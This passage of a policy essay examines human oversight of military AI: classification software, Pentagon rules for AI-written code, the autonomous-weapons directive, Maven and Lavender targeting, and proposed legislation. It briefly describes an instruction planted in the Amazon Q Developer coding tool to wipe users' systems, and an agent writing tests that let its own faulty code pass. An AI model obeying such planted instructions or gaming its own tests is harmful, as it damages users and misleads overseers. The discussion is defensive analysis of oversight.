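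If the trial succeeds, ACME will become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for original decisions across the department. That could mean a searchable library of what officials have decided, or software that makes the decisions itself. Even a library would need careful checking, because staff would copy any mistake in an entry into every document on that subject.

### Who may classify or release

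Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, still governs classification. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials with written authority can make original decisions, and they must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. Staff who apply an existing guide need no such authority, but they must be identified on each document. The power to declassify belongs to the official who made the original decision, that official's successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority to declassify. Under the order, ACME can therefore recommend decisions, but a person has to hold the authority for them. Records of permanent historical value are a partial exception, because they lose their classification automatically after 25 years unless the government exempts them.

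It is less clear how closely that person must review ACME's recommendations. The passages on ACME's role that Lawrence quotes from the memo contain no rule on human review. A March notice from the Information Security Oversight Office, ISOO (2026), confirms that the executive order applies to AI systems. The notice also bars staff from entering classified information into any AI connected to the internet or to a network that isn't approved for such information, but it has no rule for checking an AI's classification decisions. An official could satisfy the requirement for human authority by approving thousands of ACME's recommendations at once.

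### Why the two errors need different checks

If ACME marks a harmless document as secret, someone can correct the marking later, but a wrongful public release usually cannot be undone. The same is true of disclosing a patient's diagnosis. The executive order lets the government reclassify released information only under narrow conditions, including that it can reasonably recover the information without drawing attention to it. That is rarely possible once a document is online.

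Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that most information isn't sensitive enough for a misclassification to matter much. But he worries that AI could make serious mistakes faster, and that an adversary could get wrongly shared information from an ally with weaker security.

An example with invented figures shows how the checks should differ. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 old documents contain a real secret, and that the AI misses 2% of the secrets and recommends withholding 10% of the harmless documents.

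| The AI's recommendation | Contain a secret | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | 85,500 | 85,600 |
| Keep secret | 4,900 | 9,500 | 14,400 |

The "keep secret" pile contains 95 times as many mistakes. But suppose that a wrongful release does 10,000 points of harm on average, while a wrongful retention does 5. Suppose also that human review adds a burden of 5 points per document and catches 80% of the mistakes.

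| What people review | Cost of the review | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every proposed release | 428,000 | 800,000 | 372,000 |
| Every proposed retention | 72,000 | 38,000 | −34,000 |

It is worth reviewing every release but only a sample of retained documents. A sample of 500 would take only 2,500 points and might show that the AI withholds everything that mentions an air base that closed in 1994. Staff could then correct the rule and release all the affected documents, including those outside the sample. A sample taken after release could reveal a similar pattern, but any secrets in the released documents would already be out.

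The result depends heavily on the figures. Full review of releases is worthwhile only if a wrongful release is at least 1,070 times as harmful as a wrongful retention. Nobody can measure that ratio well, because the harm from a wrongful release ranges from nothing to the death of an informant.

Whether the review saves more than it costs also depends on the reviewers, who would find a secret in only one of every 856 documents. If boredom lowered their catch rate to 40%, the review would cost more than it saved. At about 14%, the rate Anthropic's testers achieved, it would cost three times what it saved. The department could measure the catch rate by planting secrets, and could rank documents by risk to give reviewers more time for the riskiest ones. For dull categories, such as canteen accounts from the 1970s, an official could approve a whole batch after reading a sample, as long as the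 department releases nothing before that approval.

Wrongly withholding information can't always be put right later, however. The Air Force wants ACME to support Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme for sharing data quickly among forces during operations. If the system delays an ally's access to an attack warning by two days, correcting the marking afterwards won't help. In operations, the sender or the ally needs a quick way to have a person reconsider the marking.

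The department also has to decide what counts as a mistake. If developers train ACME on officials' past markings, it may learn to over-classify as they do, and a test that measures agreement with those officials would score those errors as correct. In a better test, several experts would classify the same documents independently, without seeing ACME's answers, and would apply the executive order's rule against classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to.

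### Harmless documents that reveal a secret together

Unclassified documents can, when read together, suggest which military unit is going where, and when. For example, a supply office might order Arctic clothing for a particular battalion, an Arctic airfield might book extra fuel for the second week of February, and the battalion's newsletter might announce that leave is cancelled that week.

The executive order allows officials to classify such a combination if it reveals a connection that deserves protection and that none of the documents reveals alone. These combinations are hard to find. A reviewer who reads one document at a time would approve all three, just as the drug company's reviewers missed the pattern in its deviation ratings. The 85,600 documents in the release pile form about 3.7 billion pairs, not counting groups of three or combinations with information that is already public.

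Software could search for combinations that identify a unit, a place and a date. The Mack Institute cautions that poorly designed AI tools can make the problem worse when they break documents into fragments, and argues for keeping a human in the loop. An adversary can run the same kind of search and keep adding documents for years. Wallin warned that faster declassification may make this easier. An official who approves a release therefore needs to know what each document contains and what the whole batch reveals when combined with earlier releases.

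### What AI-written code has to pass

The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) is an instruction on how the department develops, buys and manages nearly all its software, except early research projects. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August and it took effect on 8 September. The instruction encourages AI coding but treats the resulting code as "unverified input".

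Suppose an agent rewrites part of a program that tracks aircraft maintenance. These are the main checks:

| Check | Who or what does it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the AI tool | The department's cybersecurity approval process | Before developers use the tool |
| Look for bugs, security flaws, safety problems and licence violations | People, software or both | Before the code joins the program |
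| Approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions | A person | For every such change |
| Scan for vulnerabilities and record the software's components and origin | Software, as far as possible | Continuously |
| Try to break into the system | Independent government testers | Periodically |
| Authorise the system to operate | An authorising official | Before use, with continuing evidence afterwards |

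The check on the tool matters because an attacker who controls it can reach everyone who uses it. War on the Rocks reports that in July 2025 an attacker planted an instruction in Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding tool with more than 964,000 installations. The instruction was to wipe users' systems and delete their cloud resources, and it failed only because the attacker had made a syntax error. The department's rules require approved tools to allow auditing. Suppliers must also guarantee by contract that they won't use government data to train models outside the department.

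The instruction requires a person to approve a change only if it affects a security- or safety-critical function, but it doesn't define "critical". Changing how users log in clearly qualifies. Changing how the maintenance program displays dates may look trivial, but it could swap the day and the month, so that an inspection due on 4 March appears as due on 3 April. Each part of the department has to design its own review, and labelling critical functions in advance would be safer than letting the agent or a hurried developer decide each time.

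The instruction gives developers reasons to hurry. It directs them to automate checks as far as practical and to test continuously rather than only at the end. Because human approval delays changes, teams may be tempted to classify fewer of them as critical. Managers could detect this by tracking the share of changes that each team sends for approval.

Automatic tests have a similar weakness if an agent writes both the code and the tests. An agent that misunderstood the date format could write a test that expects the wrong date, and the faulty program would pass. The instruction requires developers to review AI-written tests as well as code. For an independent check, a person could take some of the expected results from the aircraft's maintenance manual.

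Some military developers already review AI code strictly. GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer* reports that developers at the Navy's Dahlgren weapons centre have the final say, and that teams there reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it goes into use. That figure suggests that they don't approve code just out of habit, but it doesn't show how many faults remain in the code they accept. As models improve, reviewers will find fewer faults and may look less carefully.

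### Accepting the risk and undoing a change

Developers remain "fully accountable" for AI-generated code, but the authorising official considers the security evidence and decides whether to accept the risk and let the system operate. The department's AI cybersecurity guide (DoD, 2025) places AI systems under the same risk-management policy as other software.

The department prefers continuous authorisation, in which the official approves how a team builds and tests its software and then relies on a steady flow of evidence, most of it collected automatically. This is like approving a round of laboratory experiments instead of each mixture. It works if the evidence would reveal a bad change, but a security scan is not designed to detect a swapped date.

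Officials must also accept standard evidence from other parts of the department instead of repeating the assessment. This saves work, but if one team's tests miss a flaw in a shared component, every system that reuses the component may have the same flaw. The periodic government tests are the best protection against this, because they don't rely only on the developers' own evidence.

The instruction requires teams to address rollback (restoring an earlier version of the software), but it sets no deadline and doesn't specify who can order it. Code.mil's *Fundamentals for Designing an AI-Augmented Tool Chain*, a Defense Department playbook, recommends that teams be able to roll back the AI model as well as the code and settings it produced. Otherwise a faulty model could repeat its mistake. The instruction also requires a record of the models and versions a team used, which would help staff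 find other code written by a faulty model.

Rollback restores the program but doesn't undo what happened while the faulty version was running. The maintenance program would show the correct date again, but someone would still have to find every aircraft that flew without its inspection. If the change had exposed secret data to outsiders, restoring the old code would not make the data secret again. For changes like these, approval beforehand is worth the delay even though the code is easy to restore.

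Parts of the department can request exceptions to the instruction, and the clause that allows this doesn't rule out exceptions to the human approval requirement. The protection this requirement gives will depend partly on how many exceptions the department grants.

### Britain's rules on responsibility

Britain has a broader policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), which covers AI throughout defence, including language models in personnel systems and AI that helps to plan logistics. It excludes common office tools where the risk is low. A British equivalent of ACME would almost certainly fall under it.

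The policy requires a statement, for every agreed use of an AI system, of where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible. It also extends responsibility beyond the operator to people who shaped the system earlier, such as those who chose its training data. If a British system wrongly released a secret, the ministry couldn't blame only the clerk who approved the document. UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that every major organisation in the ministry has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance with its ethical principles for AI.

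Under the policy, a relevant expert "should" check AI output that supports an important or risky decision. The policy reserves "must" for compulsory steps, so it doesn't require a person to approve every output. It also recommends identifying other sources of information when an AI advises an operator, which would make outside validation easier. The British policy is clearer about who is responsible, but the American software instruction is stricter about approval because it requires a person to approve every AI-generated change to a critical function.

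One British rule would be especially relevant to ACME. A model built with classified data must be classified at least as highly as the data, and its developers must consider whether combining the data calls for a higher classification. A complete library of American classification decisions would show a spy what the United States considers secret, even if it contained none of the underlying documents.

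In Britain, too, the level of approval depends on the risk. Individual defence organisations can approve uses with a minor or moderate ethical risk, and a department-wide body considers major ones. Severe and critical risks go to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers. If a system in operation goes outside acceptable bounds, staff must take it out of use until the right level of management has reviewed it.

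The ministry's method is weak because, unlike VITAL, it rates the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A classification system rated a severe risk without a human reviewer could therefore be rated a moderate one with a reviewer whom nobody has tested, and the decision to use it would then be made at a less senior level. According to *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, the ministry's toolkit for assessing these risks isn't available to the public, so outsiders can't check whether it requires evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

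## Human judgment over the use of force

Nobody can undo a missile strike on the wrong building, so the use of force is the clearest case for human approval beforehand. American officials often describe such approval as existing policy. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often say it does.

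### How the directive sorts weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the current public text of Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can choose and attack targets with no further action by its operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator and time the shot, but it attacks only targets that an operator has selected.

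An operator can also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank is too broad to count. Drones sent against ten tanks on a certain road are therefore semi-autonomous, while drones sent to destroy any tank in the valley are autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that if the ten tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the group.

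Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how a force chooses to use it. Just Security reports that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole attack with a person only supervising, but that an operator reportedly makes the final decision on each target. A change in software or orders could make the drone an autonomous weapon without changing its appearance.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

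The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators of these weapons exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. A commander who plans to bomb a bridge may have days, while a ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile. The crew can't approve each interception, so it exercises its judgment when it switches the defences on.

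Under this rule, people can exercise judgment before the weapon has found a target, by choosing the area, the period and the kind of target. The directive does not require a person to approve each engagement. If it did, the department would not need a process for approving weapons that engage targets without further intervention. Before the 2023 revision, the think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, and the revision didn't add it. Craig Martell, then the department's AI chief, was more candid than the official who spoke to NOTUS. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

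Under the directive, an activated weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off. These limits resemble a hospital's standing orders, but a standing order for heart tracings is safe because the test is harmless. A weapon that stays within its permitted area can still kill civilians who have driven into that area.

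### Testing, senior review and exemptions

Weapons must go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt, including a search for unexpected behaviour. After a software change, testers must confirm that the critical safety features still work. They must also show that engineers can reprogram AI systems quickly.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before forces may use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. At the first review, the officials check the design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second, they need evidence that the tests, training and controls allow appropriate human judgment. A weapon must go through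 both reviews again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

| System | Who selects the target | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that homes in on a ship chosen by an operator | The operator | Not required |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | The weapon, while a person can stop it | Not required |
| Device that disables enemy equipment without lethal or physical force | The weapon | Not required |
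| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | The weapon | Required twice, unless waived |
| Software that recommends targets to an officer | The officer, from the software's list | The directive probably doesn't apply |

The exemption for supervised defences is narrow. It covers strikes on objects, not people, and only to stop urgent or overwhelming attacks on bases, vehicles or vessels. The exemption is reasonable because an incoming missile is fairly easy to identify and waiting for approval could kill the crew.

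The waiver is more open to abuse. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define the phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts, though the rules on human judgment and testing still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a loophole and notes that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review by 2019. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or developers had avoided it by keeping their weapons semi-autonomous. The Arms Control Association suggests that the review may make autonomous weapons easier to develop, since it gives developers a recognised route to approval.

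### Software that recommends targets

The directive excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, and this is its most important gap for AI agents. An agent that searches intelligence reports and proposes targets isn't a weapon, so the directive doesn't cover it. If an officer accepts a proposal and sends a guided bomb to the coordinates, the bomb counts as semi-autonomous because a human selected the target. The directive has no test of whether the officer examined the evidence or only pressed "accept".

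Such agents are already on offer. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) describes one and reports continuing concerns about how the military will govern them. Just Security considers it unclear where AI agents that plan multi-step actions would fall under the directive. It also expects autonomy to be increasingly found in networks that connect many platforms, and a policy written for single weapons handles such networks badly.

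In a June 2026 memorandum, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, by early September. Weaver (2026) reported the order on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. There was no public sign of a revised directive by early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though the department may have finished a revision without publishing it.

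Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast. Michael Horowitz, who led the update of the directive under President Biden, was less worried about the revision because he expects the military to want weapons that work reliably. That is a good reason to expect thorough testing of weapons, but it is less reassuring about software that recommends targets, because a weapon can work as intended and still hit a target that the software was wrong to recommend.

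### A doctrine in which AI starts some of the work

The directive governs which weapons the department may build and use, while doctrine guides commanders in planning and carrying out attacks. The department approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but didn't publish it. Bloomberg obtained internal documents and reported the change in June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises that report. Under the existing procedures, a human starts each action. The new text describes possible systems in which AI starts some steps of the targeting process while a human supervises.

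In *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, Wondrasek (2026) quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This quotation doesn't establish Wondrasek's conclusion that people will go from starting strikes to monitoring strikes that an AI has started. The AI's action could be sending a drone to photograph a suspected missile launcher, which gathers evidence and which an officer can call off. It could also be assigning a missile to the launcher, which leaves the officer only the time before impact to object.

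A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders still decide on the use of force. According to Wondrasek, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. Both statements are compatible with a system in which an AI prepares everything and an officer has a few seconds to stop it. While the doctrine is secret, outsiders can't tell which steps need approval beforehand.

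### Is another look worth it?

The law of war already requires evidence before an attack. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't. If they doubt whether a school or a house has a military use, they must presume it doesn't. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military situation, so the duty doesn't require unlimited checking.

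Suppose an AI-assisted system reports two mobile missile launchers in a warehouse at the edge of a town. Its evidence is a radio message from this morning and a satellite image from yesterday showing large trucks outside. The commander can strike now or first send a drone for a closer look.

The drone would take half an hour. Air defences might shoot it down, or the launcher crews might notice it and leave, and the missiles could then kill people elsewhere. But the trucks may belong to a food company, or families may be sheltering in the building. A closer look could lead the commander to cancel the strike, wait until the families leave, or use a smaller bomb.

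Like a medical test, the drone flight is useful only if it could change the decision. It would add little if officers had watched the launchers drive into the warehouse ten minutes earlier and nobody else was nearby. It would also be pointless if the commander would bomb the warehouse whatever the drone showed, but then the fault would lie with the commander.

An officer can gather some evidence with far fewer resources than a flight requires. It takes minutes to find out how old the warehouse's entry in the target database is, whether the building is on the list of protected sites, and what recent satellite images show. An AI agent could help by searching thousands of images for playgrounds or queues of people, which it can do faster than any analyst. To be a useful check, it should look for reasons against the strike as well as for it.

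Whether to delay a strike for another check depends on the target. If crews are raising a missile to fire at a city, a half-hour delay may lead to hundreds of deaths, and another flight may no longer be feasible. A headquarters building will still be there tomorrow, so there is rarely a good reason to skip the check. For targets between these extremes, the pressure may come from the attacker's own schedule. A plan to hit a thousand targets in a day creates a deadline for each of them, even those that cannot move.

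The value-of-information rule needs two corrections before a commander can use it. First, deliberately attacking civilians is illegal however great the military benefit, so civilian status is a constraint, like a patient's refusal of a spinal tap. Second, the losses fall on different people, since the commander's own side loses the drone or the target, while the people in the town suffer from a mistake. A commander who counts mainly their own side's losses will check too little, which is one reason to have a legal duty to verify instead of leaving the decision to each commander.

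*Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page American manual on developing and validating targets. The manual acknowledges that careless work can, in extreme cases, harm the country's strategic position. It is unclear whether people will still have time to follow such procedures when AI is used.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the main American system for this work. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says it brings data from many sources onto a single display. Its AI tools combine intelligence, identify and track objects and people, and draft and compare possible courses of action. RUSI stresses that the software does not simply turn raw data into approved targets. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported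 in March that every American regional command already used Maven.

The official account is that AI speeds up the work and people make the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, wrote on 11 March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, while AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes this statement and reports that, with Maven, 20 people in an Army corps did the targeting work that had needed 2,000 in 2003.

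The American campaign against Iran showed the scale this allows. *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in about the first week. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Schogol, 2026) cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's AI chief that 2,000 munitions were used against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. These official figures measure speed and volume, but the military has published nothing comparable on how many proposed targets its officers rejected or how many mistakes they caught.

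The journalist Katrina Manson has written a book about Maven. GZERO Media (2026) reports her finding that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, among them Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards. She says that commanders formally make the final decision, but that the process is now so fast that they are becoming less able to cross-check.

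A rough calculation shows how this could happen. If 100 analysts each work a 12-hour shift, they can spend 72 minutes on each target if there are 1,000, but only about 14 minutes if there are 5,000. The military could keep spending 72 minutes on each target by hiring 400 more analysts, but it adopted the software partly so that it would need fewer people.

The pace of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners may have prepared many of the Iranian targets months earlier. Early preparation gives them more time to check each target, but the evidence can go out of date before the strike. NOTUS reports that in the first days of the war, American forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that their records listed as a military facility, reportedly because the data were old. Wondrasek says about 120 children were reported killed there, in the town of Minab, and that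 the Pentagon announced an investigation.

These reports don't establish that an AI chose the school, and an old record would mislead a human planner just as easily. But the case shows why a final approval may not help. An officer who sees "military facility" on the screen has no reason to object, and a second officer who reads the same record is no more likely to catch the error. The useful check would have been a recent image or a current map, together with a rule that blocks a strike when the evidence is older than a set limit. He and Yu's software for computer infrastructure applies a similar rule before it lets an agent switch databases.

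### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The most detailed account of hurried approval is about Israel's war in Gaza. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) lists the Israeli systems Lavender and Gospel among the AI tools that armed forces have used for precision targeting in active conflicts. Gospel recommends buildings as targets, while Lavender focuses on people.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an April 2024 article by Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that the system rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. The officers said the army approved Lavender for wide use after a manual check of several hundred names found it right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent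 about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

The Israeli military rejected this account and said it doesn't use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the military was permitted to attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

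The two accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but less about the review. The military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did, so both could be accurate if analysts didn't follow the rules. Anonymous officers can exaggerate or generalise from their own unit, though six people gave Abraham broadly consistent accounts. The military has an interest in denying those accounts. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, which sources they opened and how many names they rejected could settle the matter, but the military hasn't published any.

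If the officers are right, the review was almost worthless as a check on identity. Confirming that the target was a man would catch an error only when the person wrongly marked was a woman, so it would miss a male civilian who shared a fighter's name or had inherited a fighter's phone. A 10% error rate would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were wrongly marked, though the army didn't attack everyone on it. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about five working weeks.

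The sample check also illustrates the difference between validating a system and checking one of its outputs. If a system is right 90% of the time in a test, one name in ten is wrong, which is a reason to review every name carefully. The officers say the result led to less careful review instead.

### Making an approval count

Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-assisted decisions, because the AI also shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, considers a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on an AI-written recommendation. It notes that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for judging the commander's decision.

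The National Defense University's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* proposes giving AI more freedom to combine intelligence and classify sensor data, while requiring immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and attacking a target. This puts the approval just before the irreversible step. But the school was already recorded as a "military facility" before any such step, so someone also has to check the data that the AI combines.

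Wondrasek describes more specific proposals by Eli Talbert. One person would find the target, as analyst, and another would authorise the attack, as commander. The software would hide its confidence score until the analyst had recorded a first judgment, and the analyst would have to write a one-sentence reason. Hiding the score should reduce automation bias, though the doctors who committed to a diagnosis before seeing an AI's answer still abandoned many correct diagnoses. A one-sentence reason is a weak safeguard by itself, because a hurried analyst can copy it from the software.

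It would be better to require the analyst to name one piece of evidence that didn't come through the recommending system. Armed forces could also test their reviewers in exercises by planting false targets, such as a clinic with an outdated label, and counting how many the reviewers reject at wartime speed. If reviewers catch most of them with ten minutes per target but few with one minute, the commander knows roughly how fast they can work and still catch most false targets.

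### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in its version of the 2027 defence bill, which it finished on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the rules would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. A measure by Senator Mark Kelly aims to ensure that responsibility, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

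The text goes further than the directive by listing what a system must have:

- supervision by human operators, with enough information for them to monitor it
- a way to intervene or end an attack, and a fail-safe that allows manual control
- records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

It would also make the senior review a legal requirement, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It also encourages the department to make the most of these technologies. It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and NOTUS notes that it still doesn't specify what human judgment would look like.

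The records could be the most useful part, because investigators could use them after a mistake to find out whether the system had relied on an old entry and what the officer saw. The rule on intervention may be the hardest to meet. A drone that keeps searching for targets after the enemy jams its radio link can't receive an order to stop, so a strict reading of the rule would ban it or require it to abandon the attack when it loses contact. The testing office that would check these systems might lack staff, because the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

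The House committee's version deals more directly with Maven and similar software. It would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The article quotes Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, who calls this a "big change". The extension would bring AI that writes target lists under the policy, which does not currently cover it.

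Neither committee's text is law. The Senate version had not reached the floor when NOTUS reported on it in the summer, and the two chambers have to agree on a single bill before the president can sign it. In the meantime, the department is expanding its use of autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans for a new command for drones and robots that would begin work by October 2027. The command needs legislation too, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

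### A treaty or flexible judgment

Human Rights Watch calls the American directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments want a binding treaty that guarantees "meaningful human control". *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Department of Defense should adopt that standard. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would restrict the rest by target, place and duration, and require human supervision.

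Supporters of a strict rule have a good argument from experience. If the "appropriate" level of human judgment depends on the time available, every increase in speed lowers the standard without anyone deciding to lower it. A fixed rule would force a military to slow down or find more reviewers. It would also make it harder to blame software for a mistake, because a named person would have made each decision.

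The case for flexibility is strongest in defence against missiles, because people under attack would die if each shot required approval. Jamming is another argument for it, since drones in Ukraine often lose contact with their operators and would be much less useful under a rule that required contact until impact. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran are trying to replace humans with AI, including in weapons that fire automatically when they detect movement. That may show that restraint is a military disadvantage, but it doesn't show that such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians.

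Flexible judgment also avoids placing too much trust in formal approval. A treaty that required human approval for every attack could have permitted the 20-second reviews that Abraham's sources described. A useful rule must specify what the person needs, including time, authority to refuse, and evidence from outside the system. It could be strict for attacks on people and in towns, and looser for shooting down missiles at sea. The American directive already makes part of this distinction, since its exemption for supervised defences applies only when the targets are objects.

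Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of experts has been working on a draft text, but the group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the text. The UN wanted a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further talks, with three against and 15 abstentions. Just Security reported in July 2026 that the main goals remained unmet, partly because countries disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The experts' mandate runs to a review conference in November 2026, and Wondrasek notes that there was still no treaty two months before that date. Nearly 60 countries have signed a non-binding, American-led declaration on responsible military AI.

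The European Union's AI Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't fill the gap. Its rules on human oversight will apply to software that ranks emergency patients in a European hospital, but not to software that ranks people for attack.

Even if governments agreed on a rule, they would struggle to check whether others were obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the need for approval. The best evidence would be the logs of each attack, which armed forces are unlikely to show to their rivals. A strict treaty would therefore depend heavily on each country's own investigators and courts, which can demand the logs only if the law requires someone to keep them.
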